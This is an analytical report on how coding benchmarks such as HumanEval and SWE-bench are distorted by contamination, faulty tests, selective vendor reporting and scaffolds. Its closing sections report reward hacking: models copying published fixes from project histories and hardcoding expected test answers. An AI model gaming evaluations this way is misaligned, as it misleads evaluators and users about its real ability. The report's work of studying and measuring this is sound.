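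Jain and colleagues also compared 2023–24 models on HumanEval+ and on LiveCodeBench's easy problems from September 2023 onwards. The correlation was 0.72, and the models fell into two groups. Base models and models available only through a company's service did about equally well on both benchmarks. Many open models with additional training did well on HumanEval+ and poorly on the new problems. The smallest DeepSeek model in this second group, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 60% on HumanEval+ and 26% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. It beat Command R+, a model nearly a hundred times larger, on HumanEval+ but did significantly worse than Command R+ on the new problems.

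The base models did not show this gap, so it probably arises in later training, where developers use datasets such as evol-instruct. It need not come from memorised answers, because a small model that has practised on thousands of short functions may have learned to write them well but still be bad at contest problems. Even then, HumanEval+ would be a misleading guide for anyone who wants help with other kinds of programs.

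### Leakage or harder problems?

A before-and-after comparison can suggest leakage even when leakage is impossible. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading models on forecasting questions about events that were all settled after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions. Models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoff, and this advantage shrinks for later events.

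A second model with a different training cutoff can serve as a control to separate leakage from changes in problem difficulty. Suppose a model's score falls from 50% to 35% at its cutoff, while the control's falls from 70% to 64% on the same problems. The later problems were evidently harder, which explains 6 points of the first model's 15-point drop. The other 9 points are the estimate of leakage, assuming the harder problems lower both models' scores equally.

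Zhang and Stadie applied this to LiveCodeBench, which by then had 1,055 problems, using models whose training data ran into 2025 as controls. The excess drop was 9.0 points for GPT-4o at its October 2023 cutoff and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at any of the five other dates tested. This is much better evidence of leakage than the raw drops, because a change in the contests would have affected both models at the same time. The estimates apply to problems from within about five months of the cutoff. Older problems could have a larger effect because people have had longer to discuss them online.

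*AlgoBench* (2026) allows a similar calculation. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of programming problems from 2020 and 63.8% of those from 2024. On altered versions of the same problems, its scores work out at 44.2% and 40.7%. If the altered versions reflect how hard each year's problems are, difficulty explains only 3.5 points of the 18.6-point drop, and familiarity with the older originals could explain the other 15. But GPT-4o also scored 23 points lower on the altered 2024 problems than on the originals, most of which it cannot have seen. The gap between original and altered scores therefore does not measure memorisation by itself.

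A contaminated model may also show no drop in scores after its training cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower on original problems published after their cutoffs than on earlier ones, but showed no clear drop on the rewritten versions. The older originals were presumably in both models' training data, so the advantage from memorization seems to have depended on the wording. A benchmark of reworded problems could therefore look free of contamination even when its sources are in the training data.

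### How much exposure is worth

A model can still fail a problem whose solution appeared in its training data. One MBPP problem asks for the closest smaller number than n, and the solution is n − 1. StarCoderBase, an open code model trained on the Stack, had seen matching code at least ten times and still got it wrong. Riddell and colleagues suggest that code this simple is hard to connect with any particular description. Based on controlled experiments on several programming tasks, *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) also disputes that contamination always inflates scores. In *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024), code models often did better on recent or restructured code than on code they had probably trained on.

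On average, though, exposure seems to help. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems whose solutions were in its training data and 33.8% of the others. To check whether the 104 problems were easier, Riddell and colleagues looked at CodeGen-NL, a model trained on the Pile, which contained only 2 of their solutions. It solved 11.5% of them, compared with 19.6% of MBPP as a whole, so they were probably harder than average. If StarCoderBase had done only as well on them as on the rest, its overall score would have been about 8 points lower. The same check isn't possible for HumanEval, because most of the solutions that appear in the Pile are also in the Stack, StarCoderBase's training data.

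Benchmark questions raise scores much more when the training data contains many copies of them. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed an experiment in which researchers trained the same model twice, once with benchmark questions planted in its data. A single copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by about 21 points and 256 copies by about 40. The questions tested general knowledge, not coding, but GitHub holds dozens of copies of every HumanEval problem.

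Part of the gain can be real learning. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MBPP and tested it on both halves. Training on exact copies raised its score on the seen half from 46.4% to 63.0% but hardly changed its score on the unseen half. Training on reworded versions raised its scores to 55.1% on the seen half and 53.6% on the unseen half. Its HumanEval score also rose, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The model had apparently become better at short Python exercises in general, an improvement that a search for memorised answers would not detect.

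Estimates of how much contamination raises recent models' scores differ widely. *BenchChecker* (2026) found that leaving out contaminated tasks changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by 42.5% for models from 2023 and 5.2% for those from 2025. The paper attributes the smaller change to newer models generalising better. Another reason may be that a model able to fix most bugs anyway has less to gain from having seen the answers. HumanEval is saturated, so contamination can hardly raise scores on it any further. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) notes that the makers of leading models have mostly stopped reporting their HumanEval scores.

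Leakage changes a ranking only if some models benefit more than others. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 older open models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks, none of them about code. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. When models deliberately trained on the test questions were added, one of them fell 17 places. The four base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* are closer to this second case, because the leakage is so uneven. ERNIE had the highest average of the four over 20 benchmarks, at 85.2%, but fell to last, at 68.6%, when leaked problems were counted as wrong.

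## Have newer and harder benchmarks avoided these faults?

As HumanEval scores neared the maximum, companies began to report results on larger tasks from real software. From August 2024 they usually used SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench.

SWE-bench came out in 2023 and draws on 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. People report bugs and request features in these projects in posts called issues. A programmer may then submit a pull request, a proposed change to the code, usually with tests to show that it works. SWE-bench uses issues that a pull request has resolved. The text of the issue is the problem statement, the tests from the pull request are used for scoring, and the programmer's change, called the gold patch, is the reference solution.

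One task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The issue reports that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django checked usernames against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python matches either the end of the text or the point just before a final line break. The gold patch replaces `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only the end of the text. A model receives the issue and Django's code from before the fix, and has to find the lines to change.

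The model doesn't see the tests, which come in two sets. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the code handles the issue correctly. For Django, such a test would submit a name with a line break at the end and check that Django rejects it. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so a failure there means the model has broken something else. The model solves the task only if its code passes every test in both sets.

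OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because some of SWE-bench's tests rejected correct fixes, many issues were vague, and some tests failed only because of how the test environment was set up. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on the 500 tasks had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark. It selected the 138 tasks that o3, its reasoning model from 2025, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

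OpenAI found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests were too strict and accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. In 26, the tests were too broad and checked for features that weren't in the problem statement. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

An example of over-strict tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a complaint that Pylint's diagrams of a project's classes ignore type hints, the notes in which a programmer states what kind of data a variable holds. The gold patch adds a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. The test file imports that function by name in its first lines, so if a model solves the problem with a function of any other name, the import fails and none of the tests run.

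One task from SymPy, an algebra library, has over-broad tests. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the issue, it misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, since 0 to the fifth power and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17. But the pull request resolved three issues and also made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the problem statement contains only the one about zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero but failed the remaining tests.

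The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 hard problems. The 82 faulty ones make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Because o3 solved those consistently, their tests are unlikely to reject most correct solutions, but they may well accept wrong ones. An audit that starts from a model's failures has little chance of finding lenient tests, the fault that EvalPlus exposed in HumanEval.

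OpenAI judged the faulty problems extremely difficult or impossible for any model or human. If they had all been impossible, no model could have scored more than 83.6%. Yet R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% in June. A model with that score fails only 22 or 23 problems, so it must have passed at least 59 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of the hidden requirements may have been easier to guess than the reviewers thought. For instance, Pylint's test file also imports `get_visibility`, so a model that follows the project's naming habits might arrive at `get_annotation`. Alternatively, the models may have already seen the answers.

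### What the models remembered

OpenAI first suspected its own models of having memorized material from the benchmark after GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests use a new Django option, `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1. An experienced Django developer might know that too, so this knowledge is an unfair advantage on the test but does not necessarily come from memorizing the benchmark.

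For a more direct check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given the problem statement, the gold patch and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. After each turn, another model rated how much new information about the task had been revealed. In the strongest cases, a further model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself.

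OpenAI published one example for each company, and the one for Gemini is the most convincing. Given only the identification number of the Django username task described above, Gemini produced the substance of the issue and both changed lines, with the correct line numbers.

GPT-5.2 received a fragment of another Django issue, about a login function that queries the database even when there is no username. It recalled the condition that the gold patch added, `if username is None or password is None`, although the fragment did not mention passwords. It put the condition in the wrong place, however, so its output was not the exact gold patch, as OpenAI describes it. The gold patch tests the condition after Django has looked for the username under an alternative name, such as an e-mail field. GPT-5.2 tested it before that step, so its version would reject a user whose username arrives under the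 alternative name.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment and four lines of code that the gold patch deleted from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The lines were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and any model attempting the task can read them there. The question had also told Claude what the fix did. This example shows that Claude had trained on Astropy's code, which is unsurprising, but it is weak evidence that Claude had seen the solution.

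OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark during training. Its evidence does not fully support this, because OpenAI reported neither how many problems each model recalled nor how much recall raised their scores. *BenchChecker* did estimate the effect on scores and found it was small for models from 2025. But faulty tests and leaked answers are worse together than either is alone. When a test requires a function name that the problem does not state, a model that has seen the solution has a large advantage over one that programs well but has not seen it.

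OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of recall on SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch.

### SWE-bench Pro and its faults

Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, built SWE-bench Pro to test larger jobs of the kind that companies give their engineers. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 1,865 problems, of which 731 are public. The public problems cover Go, TypeScript and JavaScript as well as Python, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro* describes two further sets, a held-out one whose results Scale AI never publishes and a private one with its own leaderboard. SWE-bench Pro uses the same scoring rule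 as SWE-bench.

Scale AI also tried to deal with unstated requirements. Each problem statement in SWE-bench Pro comes with a list of requirements that gives details of the gold patch, so a model can know in advance about a name like `get_annotation`. These statements can be very long. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a rival benchmark, shows one that asks for Google Books as another data source for a library catalogue. It has 6,008 characters and mentions about 39 names from the code. Few engineers would get such detailed instructions from a colleague, and a model that follows them well may still do badly with an ordinary request.

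The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter read the problem statements, the tests and the models' attempts, and marked 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. In one review of those 286, AI agents ran the tests and searched the project's code for anything that would settle an ambiguity, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they looked at the filter's analysis.

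The first review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Besides over-strict tests and problem statements that left out requirements, the reviewers found misleading statements and tests that checked too little. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit can't show how many faults it missed or how often the engineers would have called a sound task broken.

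OpenAI traces these faults to the source of the tasks. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution, and they often give the details of what they want in long discussions that the issue doesn't include. SWE-bench Pro's tasks were collected automatically from project histories, as SWE-bench's were, so it has the same problem. Extra requirements could reduce the problem but didn't remove it.

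An independent auditor warned against SWE-bench Pro the day after OpenAI recommended it in February. The auditor used Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. In one task, from the forum software NodeBB, users must be able to register with an invitation and no e-mail address. Both relevant tests supply an e-mail address, so a program that still requires one would pass.

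In another task, correct code fails the tests. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, has an operator that checks whether a value is absent from a list. The original programmer mistakenly made it do the opposite, and somebody corrected it later. The benchmark uses the tests from before the correction, which expect "false" when the operator checks whether 3 is absent from the list [5, 3.14159, 4].

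The two audits differ in emphasis, partly because of how they chose their tasks. OpenAI's filter relied in part on records of failed attempts, and a lenient test produces no failures to investigate. Even so, the engineers picked weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. In a random sample, a pass is as likely to be checked as a failure. But one person working with one model is a weaker check than five engineers per task. A third auditor reviewed all the public tasks and judged 15 to 24% of them unsolvable, but got no reply after reporting this to the benchmark's maintainers.

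### OpenAI's stake in the result

OpenAI was auditing tests that its own models compete on. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* reported that the model led SWE-bench Pro with 56.4%. Two months later, OpenAI recommended the benchmark. By June, Anthropic had reached 80.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was at 58.6%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* noted that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

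The faults are real, although the timing suited OpenAI. Anyone can inspect the public tasks, and the independent auditor had found similar faults while OpenAI was still recommending the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

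Broken tasks are also an unlikely explanation for OpenAI's deficit. Anthropic's model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 58.6%, or 587 tasks against 428. If the two models were equally good on the sound tasks, Anthropic's would have to pass 159 more of the 200 broken tasks than GPT-5.5 does, which would take something like wholesale memorisation by one model and not the other. Broken tasks could more easily explain smaller gaps, such as Claude Mythos 5's lead of 2.5 points, or 18 tasks, over its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, in R&D World's table. Verdent sensibly recommends reading the leaderboard as a few broad tiers and treating small differences as unresolved.

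A second score, calculated only on the sound tasks, would be more informative. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish one, along with its audit results, its checks for leaks and the hidden requirements in its tests. This score could differ greatly from the overall one. GPT-5.5 passed 428 tasks in total, so its score on the 531 tasks that the first review did not find broken could be anywhere from 43% to 81%, depending on how many of the broken tasks it passed.

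### What companies report in late 2026

SWE-bench does not appear among the coding results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of September 2026. OpenAI reports Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model works through a computer's command line, and two other public benchmarks for programming agents, DeepSWE and FrontierCode. It adds an index from Artificial Analysis and a set of internal database tasks that outsiders can't check. The three public benchmarks give quite different pictures of the same models:

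| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | 52.6% | 19.1% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 67.4% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (main set) | 53.3% | 50.9% | 53.4% | 43.6% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash scores almost as high as the leader on DeepSWE but far below all the other models on Terminal-Bench. A buyer who saw only one of these results could misjudge the model.

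OpenAI and Anthropic both now report results on FrontierCode. OpenAI cited version 2.0 when it announced GPT-6.2 in November, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 the same month and reported scores on both FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

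Such comparisons depend on the settings. Fable ran at the second-highest level of effort, which controls how long a model works on a task, and Carbon ran at a medium level. At its highest level, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did at the second-highest. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 1.1 with an extra instruction to follow the project's conventions and write "clean, mergeable code". It took the wording largely from its own coding product and says it did not tune it for the benchmark. However, FrontierCode grades these qualities, and Astra's score was within a fraction of a point of Claude Opus 5's.

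Companies also choose which benchmarks to show, so two companies' tables may both be accurate even when each shows its own models ahead. Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon in October with a table of 17 results. Franzen (2026) reports in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Carbon led in 15 of them and trailed an OpenAI model on one software engineering test. Twelve days later, Anthropic published a table of 15 results, and its two new models led in 13.

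### Tasks written for the test

Cognition tried to avoid the faults of SWE-bench by having people build each FrontierCode task by hand. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, often because reviewers had found errors in the original. One automated check exposed a security hole in a project's published code. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other solutions receive a weighted score for correctness and design.

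FrontierCode deliberately includes requirements that the request doesn't state. If a request mentions a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the model should fix both. A careful engineer can find the second bug by reading the code. OpenAI faulted SWE-bench for unstated requirements that can't be discovered this way, such as having to call a new function `get_annotation`. OpenAI's agents made the same distinction when they searched each project for clues before calling a task broken. Whether an engineer could infer a given requirement from the code is a matter of judgement, and in FrontierCode, Cognition and the developers it recruited make that judgement.

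Cognition also has a commercial interest, because it sells a coding agent called Devin and lists its own model, SWE-2, on the leaderboard. But among the eight models that Cognition compares on both versions, SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth on the new one.

Other new benchmarks change how the tests work. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an agent receives a finished program that it can run but not read, and must write a new one that behaves the same way. The tests check only behaviour, so a solution can't fail because of a function's name, and the agent can find out what the original does by running it. The tests still needed work, and Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* offers a replacement set of 50 tasks with additional controls for duplicated tests, unfair requirements and opportunities to cheat. Snorkel AI has an AI agent adapt the tests to each submitted solution, following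 recipes by human experts. This should prevent correct solutions from failing because they use unexpected names, but two solutions to the same task may no longer be given the same tests.

Private code offers the best protection against leaks. For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed code that companies had never put on the public internet. The best score was 38.8%, by Claude Fable 5.1 working in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. However, the benchmark has only ten tasks, and each model attempted each task eight times. If those ten are a sample of the much larger range of work that companies need done, the standard error of that score could be as high as 15 points, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

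## How can a score rise without an equal rise in ability?

Gaming means raising a score without raising the ability it is meant to measure. A developer can do this by publishing only its most flattering results, or by training a model on the kind of task that a benchmark contains. A model can also do it during the test, by satisfying the grader without doing the work. Readers cannot tell gaming from honest improvement by the score alone. An honest gain should remain when competing models are tested with the same settings, when the tasks change, and when models can no longer use the shortcuts.

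### One model, many HumanEval scores

Published HumanEval scores for the same model often differ. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (Zheng, Ning and colleagues, 2024) reports small differences for some open models. The 1.3-billion-parameter InCoder, for example, has a pass@1 of 8.9% in one paper and 11.1% in another. GPT-4's scores vary far more. OpenAI reported 67% in March 2023, and a later test gave 82%. GPT-4 reached 91% with Reflexion and 94.4% with LATS. Both are scaffolds, meaning software around a model that gives it tools, files and repeated attempts.

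The number of samples matters even more. The 34-billion-parameter Python version of Code Llama scored 53.7% with one sample per problem, 82.8% with ten and 94.7% with a hundred. Comparing its ten-sample score with GPT-4's one-sample score of 67% would make Code Llama look well ahead.

A developer may fairly search for the prompt, temperature and scaffold that suit its model, since its customers can use them too. Comparing the resulting score with a rival model's becomes misleading when the developer doesn't do the same search for the rival or takes the rival's score from an old report.

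### Did Code Llama beat GPT-4?

Meta released Code Llama on 24 August 2023. Within days, two groups reported that versions they had fine-tuned (trained further) outscored GPT-4. Phind, a startup that makes a programming assistant, reported 67.6% and 69.5% for its two versions, against 67% for GPT-4. The benchmark has 164 problems, so Phind's versions led by one problem and four problems. Phind generated one answer per problem, so a second run could have erased the smaller lead.

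On 26 August, WizardLM, a team at Microsoft, announced that its model WizardCoder had scored 73.2%. Like Phind, it compared this with the 67% that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 in March. But WizardLM (2023) also reported its own tests of OpenAI's current models. It measured 82% for GPT-4 and 72.5% for GPT-3.5, for which OpenAI had reported 48.1%.

The main comparison in WizardLM's *WizardCoder* mixes these sources, using OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 and the team's own figure for GPT-3.5, so WizardCoder appears ahead of both. In the team's own measurements, WizardCoder was about 9 points behind GPT-4 and one problem ahead of GPT-3.5. The claim was literally accurate because the comparison gave the date of the GPT-4 version, but many readers would have missed what the date implied.

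Lee (2023), in *Data Leakage in WizardCoder*, published results from an independent test by Owen Colegrove, who ran all the models himself and added problems from LeetCode:

| Problems | Code Llama 34B | WizardCoder 34B | GPT-4 (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 56.7% | 69.5% | 84.1% |
| HumanEval+ | 48.2% | 60.3% | 74.4% |
| LeetCode, easy | 53% | 68% | 88% |
| LeetCode, medium | 3% | 9% | 21% |
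| LeetCode, hard | 0% | 0% | 6% |

WizardCoder was a real improvement on Code Llama, but it was well behind GPT-4 on every row. The abstract of the team's later paper, also called *WizardCoder*, more modestly describes the model's HumanEval score as "comparable to GPT3.5".

The low figure for GPT-4 continued to influence comparisons after the correction. The Decoder's *Fine-tuned Meta Code Llama outperforms GPT-4 in key benchmark* added the 82% in an update but kept its headline. In January 2024, Zheng and colleagues concluded that the best code models outperform GPT-4 at writing code, and gave CodeFuse-CodeLlama-34B as an example. That model scored 74.4%, below the 82% their table lists for GPT-4.

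### How much the scaffold matters

HumanEval needs no scaffold, but the newer benchmarks do, because a model has to search and edit a whole project. CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, ran several models on SWE-bench Pro in Terminus-2, a plain scaffold that offers only a command line. It also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's published score |
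|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by about 4 points in the developers' own figures but trails it by 6 when both run in a common scaffold, Terminus-2. Neither ranking is simply the right one, because Terminus-2 gives a like-for-like comparison, but a programmer who pays for GPT-5.4 will probably use it in Codex.

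Other studies found that changing the scaffold had much smaller effects. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated identical runs to see how much scores vary by chance. Each scaffold came first with two of the models, and two scaffolds tied on the seventh. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the results of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Many published gains from better scaffolds come from a single run, so they may be due to chance.

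Scores did differ for particular pairings of model and scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B, the scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of them. A developer could therefore raise a model's published score without changing the model, by trying several scaffolds and reporting the best result.

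The scaffold's effect on rankings also varies between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The estimate is 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests reproducing published research, and 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, which tests using websites. The second estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

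Scaffolds differ more reliably in their use of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, than in their pass rates. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, the pass rates were within 8 points of each other, but the number of tokens used per solved task, which a leaderboard of pass rates alone does not show, was about 40 times as high in the highest-use scaffold as in the lowest.

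The large gaps for OpenAI's smaller models in Codex may come from training. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on recorded runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. If OpenAI trained its models to work in Codex, part of their skill may depend on that tool.

### Training for the test

A developer can prepare a model for a benchmark by training it on many problems of the same type, without showing it any of the test problems. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls this "biased overtraining" and distinguishes it from contamination.

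A model can gain many points on a test by learning its format. Some benchmarks come with practice questions for training, separate from the test questions. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) reports the results of training four language models on such sets. The score of one small model, GPT-Neo-1.3B, doubled from 24.2 to 48.6 on a Chinese-language benchmark, although the model had seen very little Chinese before. It probably learned the form of the questions and answers, since a set of practice questions is unlikely to have taught it much Chinese.

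HumanEval has no training set, so developers make their own. Phind trained on about 80,000 programming problems with solutions. WizardLM had a language model rewrite exercises into harder ones over several rounds. According to Lee, the team fine-tuned its model on the result after each round, measured its HumanEval score, and continued until the score peaked. Lee calls this intentional data leakage, though it might be more exact to say that the team used the test set for validation, which favours whichever round scored well by chance. Still, the gains on easy and medium LeetCode problems suggest that the training improved WizardCoder on more than HumanEval.

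Such training is often legitimate. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for models that work through a command line. The researchers checked these tasks for copies and close paraphrases of 3,251 problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. For people who use a model for command-line work, the higher score reflects a real improvement.

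A benchmark score can mislead when it is read as a sign of wider ability. Suppose that models with no special preparation fix about 20% of a company's bugs if they score 50% on HumanEval, and about 40% if they score 80%. A developer then trains one of the 50% models on short exercises until it scores 80%. Some of what it learned carries over, so it now fixes perhaps 25% of the bugs, but a buyer who relies on the earlier pattern expects 40%. Nobody has cheated, and the model is better at HumanEval's kind of problem, but its score no longer predicts how many of the company's bugs it will fix. The small DeepSeek model that did well on HumanEval+ and badly on new contest problems may be an example.

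A check for copied problems can't detect the difference, since the practice problems are new. Testing the model on another kind of work can.

### Copied fixes

An agent can also get a good score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Benchmarks built from old bugs are especially vulnerable to this because the fixes already exist. On SWE-bench Pro, some models copied fixes they found in the project's history or on the public web.

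A score that includes copied fixes overstates how many of an engineer's bugs an agent could repair, because most of the bugs that engineers give to agents have no published fix. When a fix does exist, an engineer would be glad if the agent found it, since looking things up is a normal part of programming.

Estimates of how often this happens depend on the model and on what it can reach:

- Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, found copied answers in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026).
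- At Cursor, which sells a programming tool, Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, had an AI agent review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix.
- Liu and Han discarded their early runs with web access, because DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 71% of them.

The effect on the score is smaller than these rates suggest. When Jain blocked access to the project histories and most of the internet, Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a net loss of about 103 tasks. The model had retrieved the fix in about 400 tasks, so it could evidently have solved most of them unaided. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for another run. A leading model copied the published solution on 351 of the tasks it solved, and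 it still solved 237 of those with GitHub blocked.

The losses are large enough to distort comparisons between models, because some models copy much more than others. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro under Jain's restrictions, while Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 when both had open access and 6.0 points higher when neither did. More than half of the apparent progress therefore came from access to the answers. Cursor has an interest in this result because it promotes its own private benchmark, but it also published Composer 2.5's large loss.

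Jain also saw more attempts to copy when the prompt included an instruction to keep working without stopping. This may help explain why Dan and colleagues saw so few attempts by Claude Opus 5. With the network open, only 32 of its 642 runs contacted a code-hosting site.

In other experiments, researchers plant the shortcuts themselves. *EvilGenie* (2025) uses contest problems from LiveCodeBench in a setting that makes cheating easy, and reports that some models wrote the expected test answers into their programs. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In one set of runs, an AI judge found reward hacking in 50.9% of GPT-5.4's runs and 71.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Switching to a shared scaffold made no significant difference, so the tendency seems to come from the models. These rates indicate how readily models take an easily available shortcut, but they are weak evidence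 of how many ordinary benchmarks contain one.

### Can repairs and uniform conditions restore the score?

Evaluators can address these problems by closing the shortcuts and running every model in the same way. On SWE-bench Pro, CAIS used one scaffold for all models, hid the project histories and blocked GitHub, but it warns that stronger models may find other shortcuts. Epoch AI, a research group, allows no network access on SWE-bench Verified and removes all project history dated after the issue.

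Developers have begun to do the same. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, states that the official versions of all four of its agent benchmarks allowed such copying. Poolside repaired them before testing its models and found no significant cheating in its runs.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the SWE-bench Pro tasks in its index with Datacurve's DeepSWE. The Decoder reported that Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 points to 76 and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Copying may not explain the whole change, since the new tasks also differ in other ways.

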